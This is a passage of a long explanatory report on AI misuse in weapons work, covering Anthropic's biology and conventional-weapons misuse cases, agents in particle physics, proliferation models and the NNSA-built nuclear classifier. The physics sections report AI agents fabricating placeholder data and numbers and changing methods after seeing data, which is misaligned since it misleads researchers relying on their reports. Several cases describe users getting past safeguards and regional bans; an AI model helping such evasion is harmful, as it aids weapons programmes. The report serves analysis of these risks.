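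None of the biology cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class. That may be because their safeguards are stronger. It may also be because the company released them partway through the period, which gave people less time to misuse them and investigators less time to notice.

### Do the cases point to weapons programmes?

Anthropic sees the scientists' efforts to hide their identities and locations as one of the warning signs. But it does not offer Claude in the regions where they work, so a biologist there has to get around the restriction to use Claude at all, even for cancer research.

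Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 biologists use Claude from blocked regions and 100 of them, or 1%, work for a weapons programme. All 10,000 have to get around the restriction, so learning that a particular biologist did so leaves the chance that she works on weapons at 1%.

Other behaviour could be more informative. Suppose half of the weapons scientists ask Claude to be vague about what they are studying, and only 5% of the others do. That makes 50 weapons scientists and 495 others, so someone who asks this has about a 9% chance of working on weapons. The vague progress reports in the fifth case are a similar clue, but a fairly weak one, because scientists also have innocent reasons to keep unpublished work confidential.

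The bans add little to this evidence. In both toxin cases, Anthropic gives access from an unsupported region as the reason for the ban, and it could have banned a user for that reason whatever they were researching.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that the cases do not establish that a secret weapons programme exists. He said the scientists may have got around the restrictions because they wanted secrecy, or just because they wanted the best tools for their careers. He also argued that studying the pathogens in the report is not suspicious in itself, because all of them are current public health threats somewhere in the world. A military institute is not necessarily doing offensive work either, since the US military also funds infectious disease research to protect its troops. Another expert in AI and biosecurity, who asked not to be named,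 thought the users could be legitimate researchers seeking the same help that their American and European colleagues already get.

Koblentz would judge whether research belongs to a weapons programme by looking at the scientist's publications, the institution and its funding, and any other evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic withheld most of this information, so outside experts can't make that judgement. But it shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities, who may have other intelligence to compare them with.

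Some of Anthropic's inferences also seem stronger than the evidence it has published. It calls the bird flu case evidence of active laboratory programmes, but describes the researcher's plan as in its very early phases. It thinks the group probably had physical access to the virus because of how the researcher labelled and described data. In the chikungunya case, the documents that Claude later helped to edit described the changes to the virus as weakening its functions. Anthropic does not settle whether the scientists were disguising what they were doing or the work had become less dangerous than their proposal suggested.

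Two former US officials who read the report before its release were much more alarmed than Koblentz. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times story by Volz, quotes Andrew Weber calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Weber, now at the Council on Strategic Risks, oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, saw the findings as real-world support for the concern that bad actors are covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

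Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company does not know whether the chikungunya scientists meant to make a weapon, though he found gain-of-function research at a military institution concerning.

Part of the disagreement may come from different starting assumptions. Weber says Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons, and he wants to deny their researchers access to these models. If 10% of the biologists in the invented example worked on weapons, the same request for vagueness would raise the chance that the person asking was one of them from 10% to about 53%. So two careful people could draw different conclusions from the same conversation. Anthropic chose not to name the countries, so readers can't tell which starting assumption fits which case.

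Research can also be dangerous when everyone involved means well. In the bird flu case, Anthropic mentions the risk of a laboratory accident and the possibility that someone else could misuse the results. It adds that scientists may not know what their own work is for, as was true of many people in the Soviet Biopreparat programme.

Anthropic won praise for spotting this activity and making it public from Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. But according to Gounder, he warned that these efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires companies to assess their leading models for biological risks that could threaten national security. He told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks.

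Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, which the Institute for Security and Technology published in September. Of those experts, 70% think that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or that it will within two to three years. The experts' main worry was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Anthropic's cases are poor evidence for that worry, because all five involve trained scientists and several had the backing of a state. They are more relevant to the claim that specialists will benefit first.

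### Conventional weapons

Intent is much clearer in the six conventional weapons cases. In four of them, the users were developing weapons systems, although they tried to conceal the full nature of their programmes. In the other two, the users were buying goods or gathering information, apparently for government or defence officials. How much difference Claude made remains uncertain.

| Where the users were | What they used Claude for | What resulted |
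|---|---|---|
| Northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket, and work on longer-range missiles | A rocket test that apparently failed |
| China | A specification, proposal and software for an anti-torpedo system | A proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the software |
| Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Tests in simulation, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Twelve versions of the software, with a default scenario eventually set in Taiwan |
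| Russia | Finding and buying dual-use goods, probably for government and defence customers | Tender documents and requests to suppliers |
| China | Collecting public information about directed-energy weapons | Briefings for senior officials |

The group in Yemen got furthest towards a physical weapon. Anthropic says its members used Claude in place of human software engineers, giving several copies of the model different roles, such as writing code and reviewing it. The safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. It does not name the group, but Volz and McPhillips both take it to be the Houthis, the Iran-backed militia that controls much of northern Yemen.

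This case is the closest public evidence that an AI model's help with physics and engineering has reached a weapons programme. The help came from Claude's general coding ability, which applies here because the software that steers and stabilises a rocket uses much of the same physics as software for civilian aircraft and spacecraft. None of the six cases involved nuclear weapons or particle physics.

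A single failed test is weak evidence for or against uplift. Early rocket tests often fail, with or without AI, and the fault may have had nothing to do with the software that Claude helped to write. Anthropic could see only part of the programme, and no one knows how long the group would have taken with human programmers, or whether it could have found any. But people with hardware and a clear military goal found Claude useful enough to keep working with it after a failure. The ban may also have come too late to set them back much, because they had already built simulation software that does not need Claude.

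The Yemeni group and the three other groups developing weapons systems had relevant expertise and access to hardware before they turned to Claude, so they resemble the specialist who lacks only one piece of a project. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases generally seem to have had laboratories too.

Legitimate and military work were hard to separate here too. Anthropic believes the Russian drone developers were a small freelance team and not part of the state. They claimed to have government funding, which Anthropic could not verify. Of the nine accounts Anthropic linked to the team, the team used eight only for ordinary freelance work. In the Russian procurement case, each request for a price or a supplier looked routine on its own, so the overall purpose was hard to detect.

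Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. It has also begun testing its models on simulated weapons engineering and reports consistent progress from model to model. Like the biology exams, these tests measure only the model's own performance.

### OpenAI, Google and governments

Other companies also report misuse, but their best-known cases are of a different kind. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) and *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) include influence campaigns, in which people used ChatGPT to produce and manage misleading posts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is mainly about hacking. OpenAI's February report also notes that people may use different companies' models for different parts of an operation. This is relevant to the biology cases because a company that sees only its own part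 could easily underestimate the whole operation.

The closest parallel to Anthropic's biology cases is a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities.

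According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI employees said that even high school biology students could have followed some of the instructions. OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. It lowered that rating in the autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests and can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

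These users were very different from the scientists in Anthropic's cases. They asked about weapons and poisons directly, which Anthropic considers often a sign that someone is unsophisticated. They may have included curious teenagers, novelists and people testing the model's limits, as well as some who meant harm. Getting an accurate answer also doesn't mean that a person could have used it, as Active Site's novices found in the laboratory. This is less reassuring for poisons, some of which don't require the skills needed to grow a virus.

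Pearl also describes a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles so that they could jump, then used the motorcycles in a successful attack. If the report is accurate, this is a rare example of a real attack that followed a chatbot's advice. Pearl doubts that the AI was necessary, since a good book on off-road motorcycling would probably have helped just as much. In all of these cases, an investigator who sees only the conversations usually can't tell what people could have done without AI.

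Governments have more ways than AI companies to find out about weapons programmes. Anthropic notes that government agencies, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered these programmes by examining recovered hardware and public records. It also lists government reports among the earlier sources of evidence about possible AI misuse in biology. A government may learn what a laboratory is building even if it doesn't know what the staff asked a chatbot. An AI company may know those questions but be unable to inspect the laboratory.

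How much the two learn from each other depends largely on the companies. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the authorities about the users it banned. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI commits to notifying law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A threat to poison a named person would probably meet that standard, but a scientist's request for help with a grant application that never mentions a weapon probably would not, even if the research turned out to be part of a weapons programme.

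## Could assistants for high-energy physics help with weapons?

An AI model that is good at particle physics can write scientific software, run simulations and analyse noisy measurements, and a nuclear weapons programme needs people with those skills. But such a programme also depends on different physics, on classified data and on nuclear material, which an assistant cannot supply. Experts in two recent projects expected AI to speed up or strengthen existing threats more than to create new ones. Their view rests on judgement, because the published physics tests measure what AI agents can do, not how much they help people.

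### What the assistants do

Physicists at a machine such as the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) measure known particles and search for new ones by simulating the collisions a theory predicts, choosing rules to select the interesting ones, estimating how many ordinary collisions will also pass those rules, and comparing the prediction with the data. Most of the work goes into software. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says that building and maintaining these chains of programs can take up a large part of a doctoral or postdoctoral job.

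AI agents can now do much of this. They read earlier papers, write and run the code, work out why a simulation failed and draft the report. Some also help design equipment. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) describes an agent called GRACE that searches for better detector designs within the limits of physical law. The detectors it has worked on include one for dark matter.

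A few language models are built specially for high-energy physics, but most published tests use ordinary commercial models, such as Claude or Gemini, with physics software and instructions added. The assistant is therefore usually a model that people also use for unrelated work, and someone who wanted its help with weapons-related software would not need the physics version.

### How well they do it

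In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025), Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues tested agents on a measurement of Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. They used public data from ATLAS, one of the LHC's detectors, and fixed the order of the steps in advance. One copy of a model gave instructions, and another wrote the code and corrected it when it failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted each of three stages 219 times.

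| Stage | Success rate | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 58% | All data given a weight of zero (41 of 93 failures) |
| Separating Higgs-like collisions from the rest | 88% | A file from an earlier step not found (13 of 25) |
| Sorting collisions to make the signal clearest | 74% | A function called incorrectly (26 of 57) |

The researchers tested each stage separately, so a failure at one stage did not spoil the next, as it would in a real analysis. If failures at different stages were unrelated, the agent would complete all three about 38% of the time (0.58 × 0.88 × 0.74). In 23 of the 175 failures, the agent had made up placeholder data.

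A few months later, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave agents much more freedom. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a short description of what to measure and the location of the data. The data came from CMS, another LHC detector, and from ALEPH and DELPHI, detectors at an older collider that closed in 2000. Claude planned and carried out each analysis, while other copies of the model reviewed every stage. A person had to approve the work before the agents could look at the full data.

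In March 2026, Moreno and colleagues presented nine measurements from the three experiments. Their June revision focuses on six newer analyses of ALEPH and CMS data by Claude Opus 4.8. Of the nine numbers from these analyses that could be compared with published values, eight were within two standard errors, and the ninth, a property of the Z boson, was 3.4 standard errors away. The agent traced this discrepancy to an imperfect correction in its own analysis.

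A result with a large uncertainty is more likely to agree with the published one. For the Higgs boson, the agent measured a signal strength of 1.20 ± 1.13, where 1 means Higgs bosons appear at the predicted rate and 0 means they don't appear. The published CMS figure is 1.01 ± 0.41. The agent's result is consistent with that figure, but also with there being no Higgs boson. Much of the uncertainty arises because CMS has released only part of the data its own physicists used.

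The agent's first result from the full data was lower, at 0.34 ± 1.20. It then replaced an arbitrary assumption about background collisions with a direct measurement, which moved the result close to the expected value. The new method was better, but the agent made the change after looking at the data. Physicists normally settle their methods beforehand so that they aren't tempted to adjust them until they get the answer they expect.

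The most original result was a map of how particle jets split in ALEPH data. Nobody had previously published such a map for this type of collision, and Moreno and colleagues present it as a candidate result for other physicists to check. An early draft contained the claim that the data ruled out the leading simulations, and the reviewing agents forced a correction. The agents often identified a weakness in their own work and described it accurately, but didn't fix it.

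Each analysis took the agents about ten hours, including waits for usage limits, on a subscription that costs about $200 a month. A typical analysis takes a student or postdoc years. This comparison overstates the saving, because most of the agents were repeating work with published methods and a human team's years include long rounds of review, but much of the saving is probably real.

*Collider-Bench* is a stricter test. Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Collider-Bench*, took ten tasks from four published CMS searches for new particles. Agents had to work out from the paper how the search was done, simulate it with public software and predict how many collisions of a hypothetical kind CMS would have counted in each of several ranges. They had two and a half hours and no human help. The score is the relative distance between the predicted counts ŷ and the reference counts y*:

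d = √( Σ(ŷₖ − y*ₖ)² / Σ(y*ₖ)² )

An agent would score 0.20 if its predictions were all 20% too low, and 0.50 if they were all half the right size. Faroughy and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.33, the worst score a physicist working with Claude Opus 4.7 had received on any task. Six agents, including Opus 4.7 working alone, tried each task three times. Even the best agent passed only some tasks, and none reliably matched the physicist working with Opus 4.7.

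The agents were much better at predicting how the collisions would be distributed than how many there would be. To get the total right, an agent has to combine the production rate, the amount of data and several assumptions about how particles decay. An error in any of these can change every number while the graph still looks plausible. A separate model checked 364 runs for honesty and found that agents had submitted fabricated numbers in 6% of them. Most of these runs came from smaller, cheaper models. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted usable results in every run.

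The two 2026 studies seem to disagree because they measured different things. The MIT-led team gave a newer model more time and a panel of reviewers, and mostly ran each analysis once. When it repeated the Higgs analysis with two other models, they gave noticeably different answers. Faroughy and colleagues ran each task several times and scored the results against a fixed answer, which is better evidence of reliability. Newer models have since overtaken both sets, so the gap between unsupervised and supervised agents may have narrowed.

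In November 2026, Gao and colleagues reported using a supervised agent, running on OpenAI's models, to reproduce a published study of simulated collisions at a proposed collider. The four main results came within about 2% of the originals. They told the agent not to look up the published numbers, though nothing prevented it from doing so. They then asked it an open question, why the detector distorted the measurement, and it found that one step in the selection of particles contributed most to the distortion. A person approved every major change. Gao and colleagues do not claim that the agent made them faster, because nobody had recorded how long the people spent.

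### What carries over to weapons work

The overlap between particle physics and weapons research lies mainly in general methods, which many other fields share.

| Shared method | Use in particle physics | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicting what a detector will record | Reactor safety, radiotherapy, weapons research |
| Statistics | Finding a rare signal among ordinary collisions | Almost every science, and the monitoring of nuclear tests |
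| Detectors | Identifying particles and measuring their energy | Hospital scanners, border checks for nuclear material |
| Accelerators | Producing collisions | Cancer treatment, materials research, weapons laboratories |
| Large-scale computing | Processing huge numbers of collisions | Climate science, engineering, the upkeep of nuclear stockpiles |

Mathematicians and physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, developed the Monte Carlo method in the 1940s, partly to calculate how neutrons travel. The method uses random numbers to simulate processes too complicated to solve exactly, and particle physicists now rely on it every day. As the table shows, the same skills also help people who inspect nuclear facilities or look for smuggled material, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of danger.

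Particle physics is much further from weapons than biology is. Particle physicists study how particles such as quarks and Higgs bosons behave. A weapons programme needs to understand nuclear reactions and how matter behaves under extreme conditions, and it needs engineers who can turn calculations into a working device. Even a perfect reproduction of a Higgs measurement would not show that an agent could do any of this.

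Particle physics also differs from weapons development in the data available to AI. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a report for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Bajema and Zarka (2025) argue that today's AI can directly affect a stage of weapons development only if people have turned that stage into relevant data or automated it with machines. Particle physics is unusually well suited to AI in this respect. The MIT-led team's agents could search 575 documents from the ALEPH experiment alone, and they had public data, free software and published answers to check their work against. Much of the equivalent information about nuclear weapons is secret.

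The agents in Collider-Bench had a detailed paper and good public tools and lacked only some details that the CMS team had not published, yet their totals were often badly wrong. People working on a weapon without access to restricted data would have larger gaps to fill and no published answer to check their results against. A state with its own specialists and experiments would be better able to notice errors.

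Allison and Herzog (2025) make a reasonable counterargument in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They point out that companies have no commercial reason to build a weapons assistant, but strong reasons to make general models better at mathematics, coding and science. Those improvements could help a weapons programme without anybody intending it. They also think models may pass on tacit knowledge and so reduce a programme's need for skilled staff. This argument fits Stewart's expectation that simulation code would be one of the main areas of risk, and the Yemeni group's use of Claude for rocket software. In both cases, though, the useful ability is general scientific programming, which a model would have even if its developer removed every particle physics paper from its training data.

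Getting nuclear material remains the main obstacle, and faster computer work does little to remove it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state expects its programme to take ten years, including two years of simulation and data analysis. An assistant that made this part ten times as fast would cut the total from 10 years to 8.2. That would matter to the state's neighbours, but the programme as a whole would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

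### One department for particle physics and nuclear weapons

The US Department of Energy sponsors both particle physics and nuclear weapons research. It pays for much of the country's particle physics, and one of its agencies, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), maintains the nuclear stockpile and oversees the weapons laboratories. For Collider-Bench, an ordinary civilian project, Faroughy and colleagues had a grant from the department and used one of its supercomputing centres.

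The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission now applies AI to both physics research and weapons work. President Trump established it by executive order on 24 November 2025, and *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes its aim as doubling scientific productivity within a decade. In February 2026 the department published 26 challenges for the mission, including better particle accelerators, "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos", and faster design of weapon components and systems.

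According to the Department of Energy's March slides, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), teams from the science, energy and nuclear security laboratories are jointly building the core of a shared computing platform, the American Science and Security Platform. The department says researchers have adapted URSA, an AI agent they had used in materials and fusion research, for the platform. Fermilab, the main American particle physics laboratory, leads the work on unifying collider data, which includes training models on data from several detectors.

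Funding for civilian and weapons work is partly separate. The department's $293 million call for research teams covered accelerators and particle physics but not the security challenges, which the NNSA handles through its own process. The Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* reports that a 2025 law provided $150 million for civilian work on AI for science and $115 million for the NNSA. Weapons laboratories also lead projects that are not about weapons. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

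The programme is already large, with 297 projects in its first year according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. Dille (2026) reports in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* that AI agents are in use across the national laboratories. Anthropic has a multi-year partnership with the department that could affect work at all 17 laboratories, and it earlier developed a nuclear-risk classifier with the NNSA.

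Two of the Department of Energy's AI challenges show how closely tasks in weapons research can resemble those in high-energy physics. *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (Nuclear News, 2026) describes a plan for agents that would schedule the NNSA's experiments, steer them as they run and combine the measurements with simulations. Agents in particle physics already do some of this. The department also wants to turn decades of paper records about nuclear science into a searchable archive that can feed simulations, with access controls throughout.

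If Bajema and Zarka are right that AI depends on relevant data, such an archive could make models much more useful to the people allowed to use it. Access controls would also matter more, because a searchable archive is far easier to steal than rooms full of paper.

All of this shows that the US government expects AI to help with both science and weapons, but it does not show that particle physics models help weapons designers much. Projects that share a sponsor and computers can still use very different models and data. The United States also already has nuclear weapons, as well as the restricted data and material that an outsider would lack, so any benefit to its laboratories is a poor guide to what a new programme could gain.

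### What nuclear experts expect

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, held workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center and nuclear security specialists. Its *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) concludes that the main obstacle for a malicious group is getting high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. The experts saw AI more as something that could accelerate existing threats than as a source of new ones.

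The Forum left out weapons design because outsiders can't study it properly without classified information. It looked instead at the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. The experts thought AI might help attackers combine scattered public information, refine a plan or deceive staff. None of these abilities involves particle physics, and the Forum notes that they would be just as relevant to attacks on other infrastructure.

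The Forum concludes that strengthening the security of nuclear facilities may do more good than concentrating on what models know, because knowledge that is dangerous in itself is harder for developers to identify in the nuclear field than in biology. This conclusion is convenient for AI companies, which would have less to do, but it agrees with the long history of nuclear security. The Forum also still discusses safeguards inside models, such as classifiers, and ways to limit the sensitive information that models can collect.

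Bajema and Zarka took a broader view in a year-long study, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from early research to delivery. They interviewed and surveyed specialists, many of whom advise governments, and then held an expert workshop on what might happen over the next five to ten years. They concluded that AI's effect on these weapons was in a critical period of "evolution" and was not yet a revolution. Their heading for the nuclear outlook is "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", which suggests that AI would help those who already have a programme more than newcomers.

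Bajema and Zarka also ask why anybody would use AI to develop weapons. A government with limited money might get more from another engineer or a better supplier, and greater ability does not by itself create the intention to build a weapon. They surveyed people who advise governments because there are few historical cases or good datasets, and much of the literature is speculative. These advisers may know things that others don't, but they may also share the same assumptions.

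In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), lists eight ways countries could use AI in their nuclear forces. One is weapons research, especially where large amounts of data already exist, as in simulations and studies of how weapons age. Participants thought this might be less risky than using AI to advise leaders in a crisis, which they believed could present extreme risks.

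That ranking mainly reflects the participants' worries about accidents and escalation between countries that already have nuclear weapons. In that respect, a simulation that takes months to check is plainly safer than advice to a president who has minutes to decide. The participants were not asking whether the same research tools would help another country get its first weapon, so the ranking is not evidence that such help would be small.

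None of the three groups singled out particle physics assistants as a major danger. But the Forum set aside weapons design and the Federation concentrated on countries that already have nuclear weapons, so of the three, Bajema and Zarka's 2025 survey gives the most direct evidence on new programmes. Models have improved a great deal since that survey.

### A formal model of AI and proliferation

Allison and Herzog used mathematics to explore what might happen if AI improved quickly. They treat the spread of nuclear weapons as a race between technologies that help a country build them in secret and technologies that help others find out. Their Relative Advantage Index at time t is

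RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P is a country's ability to evade detection and D is the world's ability to detect it. When the index is negative, detection has the upper hand, and when it is positive, a secret programme is more likely to succeed. They set P at 20 and D at 50 to begin with, so the index starts at −30.

They assume that P grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as the technology matures. D rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve inspections only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. Their scenarios range from "Limited AI", in which progress levels off, to "Transformative AI", in which rapid growth removes important obstacles.

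A simplified version shows how much depends on these assumptions. In it, D rises once, from 50 to 60, after five years. The growth rates and ceilings below are invented, and every case starts with the same values as Allison and Herzog's model.

| Invented ceiling for P | Invented growth rate per year | When the index turns positive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | After about 3 years |
| 100 | 0.2 | After about 9 years |
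| 45 | 0.5 | Never |

The first and last rows differ only because the person running the model chose different numbers, not because of any fact about AI or nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic, meaning an aid to thinking, and say it is not intended to predict anything. They chose the starting values to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead, and the units have no physical meaning.

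The simulations can't be evidence of uplift, because the modellers assumed the benefit of AI. Assuming a steeper curve produces a more alarming result whether or not real models help anyone.

The model is useful for showing that AI's contribution to a secret programme matters only relative to its contribution to detection, which Allison and Herzog also expect to grow. Inspectors already use machine learning to tell earthquakes from nuclear tests and to examine satellite images. The model also shows why delay could be harmful if the technologies useful to a secret programme improve smoothly and inspections only in bursts. The index cannot settle how easily countries will adopt AI. Other scholars doubt that it will be easy, since earlier technologies often disappointed programmes that lacked the skills and institutions to use them. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI models are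 so widespread that many countries will already have people who know how to use them.

### What a trial could measure

None of the particle physics studies above compared people with and without AI. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues measured agents working alone. Collider-Bench compared agents with a physicist who was also using a model, which shows what the physicist added but not how much the model helped. None of the expert assessments measured uplift in nuclear work either. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still listed shared methods for testing models in nuclear security as future work.

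There are good reasons besides a lack of interest for the absence of published trials. As in biology, the law limits how close a trial can come to real weapons work, and researchers without access to classified information might not know whether a safer task was a good substitute. Governments may also have unpublished results. Since obtaining material is the main obstacle, a trial about knowledge or software would test a stage less likely to stop a programme.

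The lack of such evidence does not mean that uplift is zero, and the biology results can't be applied to physics either. The fourfold rise in novices' odds of answering biology questions correctly doesn't measure how much AI helps trained physicists with simulations, and Active Site's disappointing laboratory results involved manual skills that a computer-based task doesn't require. People already do the physics tasks that AI does best entirely on a computer, so they might lose less of the benefit of AI's advice when they carry it out.

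Researchers could run a useful first trial without involving weapons. They could ask graduate students to reproduce published collider searches, with and without an agent, and record their accuracy and the hours they spent. Gao and colleagues propose measuring both in future tests of agents. The trial would show how much AI helps with simulation and data analysis, the easiest part of the overlap with weapons work to study. The result would not apply directly to a weapons programme, which would have different software, data and staff, but it would provide a measurement of one part of the work where there is now only a guess.

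## How are questions about nuclear weapons tested and filtered?

Testing a model's answers about nuclear weapons is harder than running a trial with collider software, which would need only public data and willing students. The facts that would show whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous are secret, so Anthropic has relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which began red-teaming Claude in April 2024. Together they built a classifier that caught 94.8% of concerning conversations in early tests. Those tests were too small to show how often it would flag harmless conversations by mistake, and neither partner has published evidence that Claude's answers were dangerous.

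### Why a company can't do this alone

A company can hire virologists to judge a model's answers about biology, and they can check many of those answers against published research. The people qualified to judge answers about nuclear weapons design need security clearances, and they can't tell the company everything they know. Even telling the company that an answer is wrong can help it narrow down the right one.

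According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers who lack realistic information about threats and weak points struggle to work out how a model might lead to harm, design a test for it, or decide which results should cause alarm. The Forum was writing about the security of nuclear materials and facilities, and the difficulty is presumably greater for weapons design.

Some sensitive information is public. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open about its safety and operations, which the Forum suggests carried less risk when people had to request documents and piece them together by hand. A model that collects and combines these documents could reveal more than any single one does, and a filter for questions about weapons physics might not catch this.

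The NNSA's first tests used Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The pilot programme ran until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive, but it planned to share what it had learned with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

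Outsiders therefore know that the agency tested Claude, but not whether it found anything worrying. More recent public documents add little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has headings for chemical and biological tests but none for nuclear ones. Someone may still have run nuclear tests and kept the results secret.

Relying on a government agency also makes the testing vulnerable to politics. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March, an NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Neither side appears to have announced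 since then whether the testing continues. If it has stopped, Anthropic can't hire a private contractor to do it instead unless the government gives that contractor access to the same secrets.

### Building the classifier

Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier in August 2025. According to the company, the NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators after a year of red-teaming. These indicators distinguish potentially concerning conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.

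Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier that works in real time. To test it, the company needed conversations with known labels. It did not want to share users' private conversations with a government agency, and the NNSA could not share its secrets. So Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

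Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. The company adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the process.

In preliminary testing, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which most news coverage reported as 96%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported that the classifier had wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless conversations, then corrected this to say that it had missed 5.2% of harmful ones. Flagging harmless conversations would mostly inconvenience students and engineers, while missing harmful ones could help someone trying to build a weapon.

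The filter's overall accuracy depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Because there were no false alarms, every mistake was a missed concerning prompt. These mistakes made up 3.8% of all the test prompts and 5.2% of the concerning ones, so about 73% of the test prompts were concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2). The share is tiny in real conversations. If only 100 in a million were concerning, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

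The absence of false alarms is only limited evidence that the filter rarely flags harmless conversations. If Anthropic used about 300 prompts, only about 80 of them were harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have roughly a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80. The usual 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate, given no false alarms in 80 prompts, is nearly 4%.

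The prompts may also have been easier than real conversations. Anthropic generated them from the agency's examples and improved the classifier over several rounds of testing. If it measured the final scores on prompts it had already used for tuning, those scores would be too high.

### A million conversations

A small difference in the false-alarm rate matters a great deal when a filter looks for something rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that people have 1,000,000 conversations with a model, of which 100 are concerning and 999,900 are harmless, and that the filter catches 95% of the concerning ones.

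| False-alarm rate | Concerning conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | About 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | About 100 | 49% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reviewer would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations to find one that was concerning. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch only four more concerning conversations, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would flag about 9,000 fewer harmless ones.

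Anthropic's small test can't quite rule out a false-positive rate of 4% for prompts like the ones it used. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 40,000 false flags. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm. This is possible and would not require nuclear secrets, because the conversations could be about ordinary coursework, news and reactor engineering.

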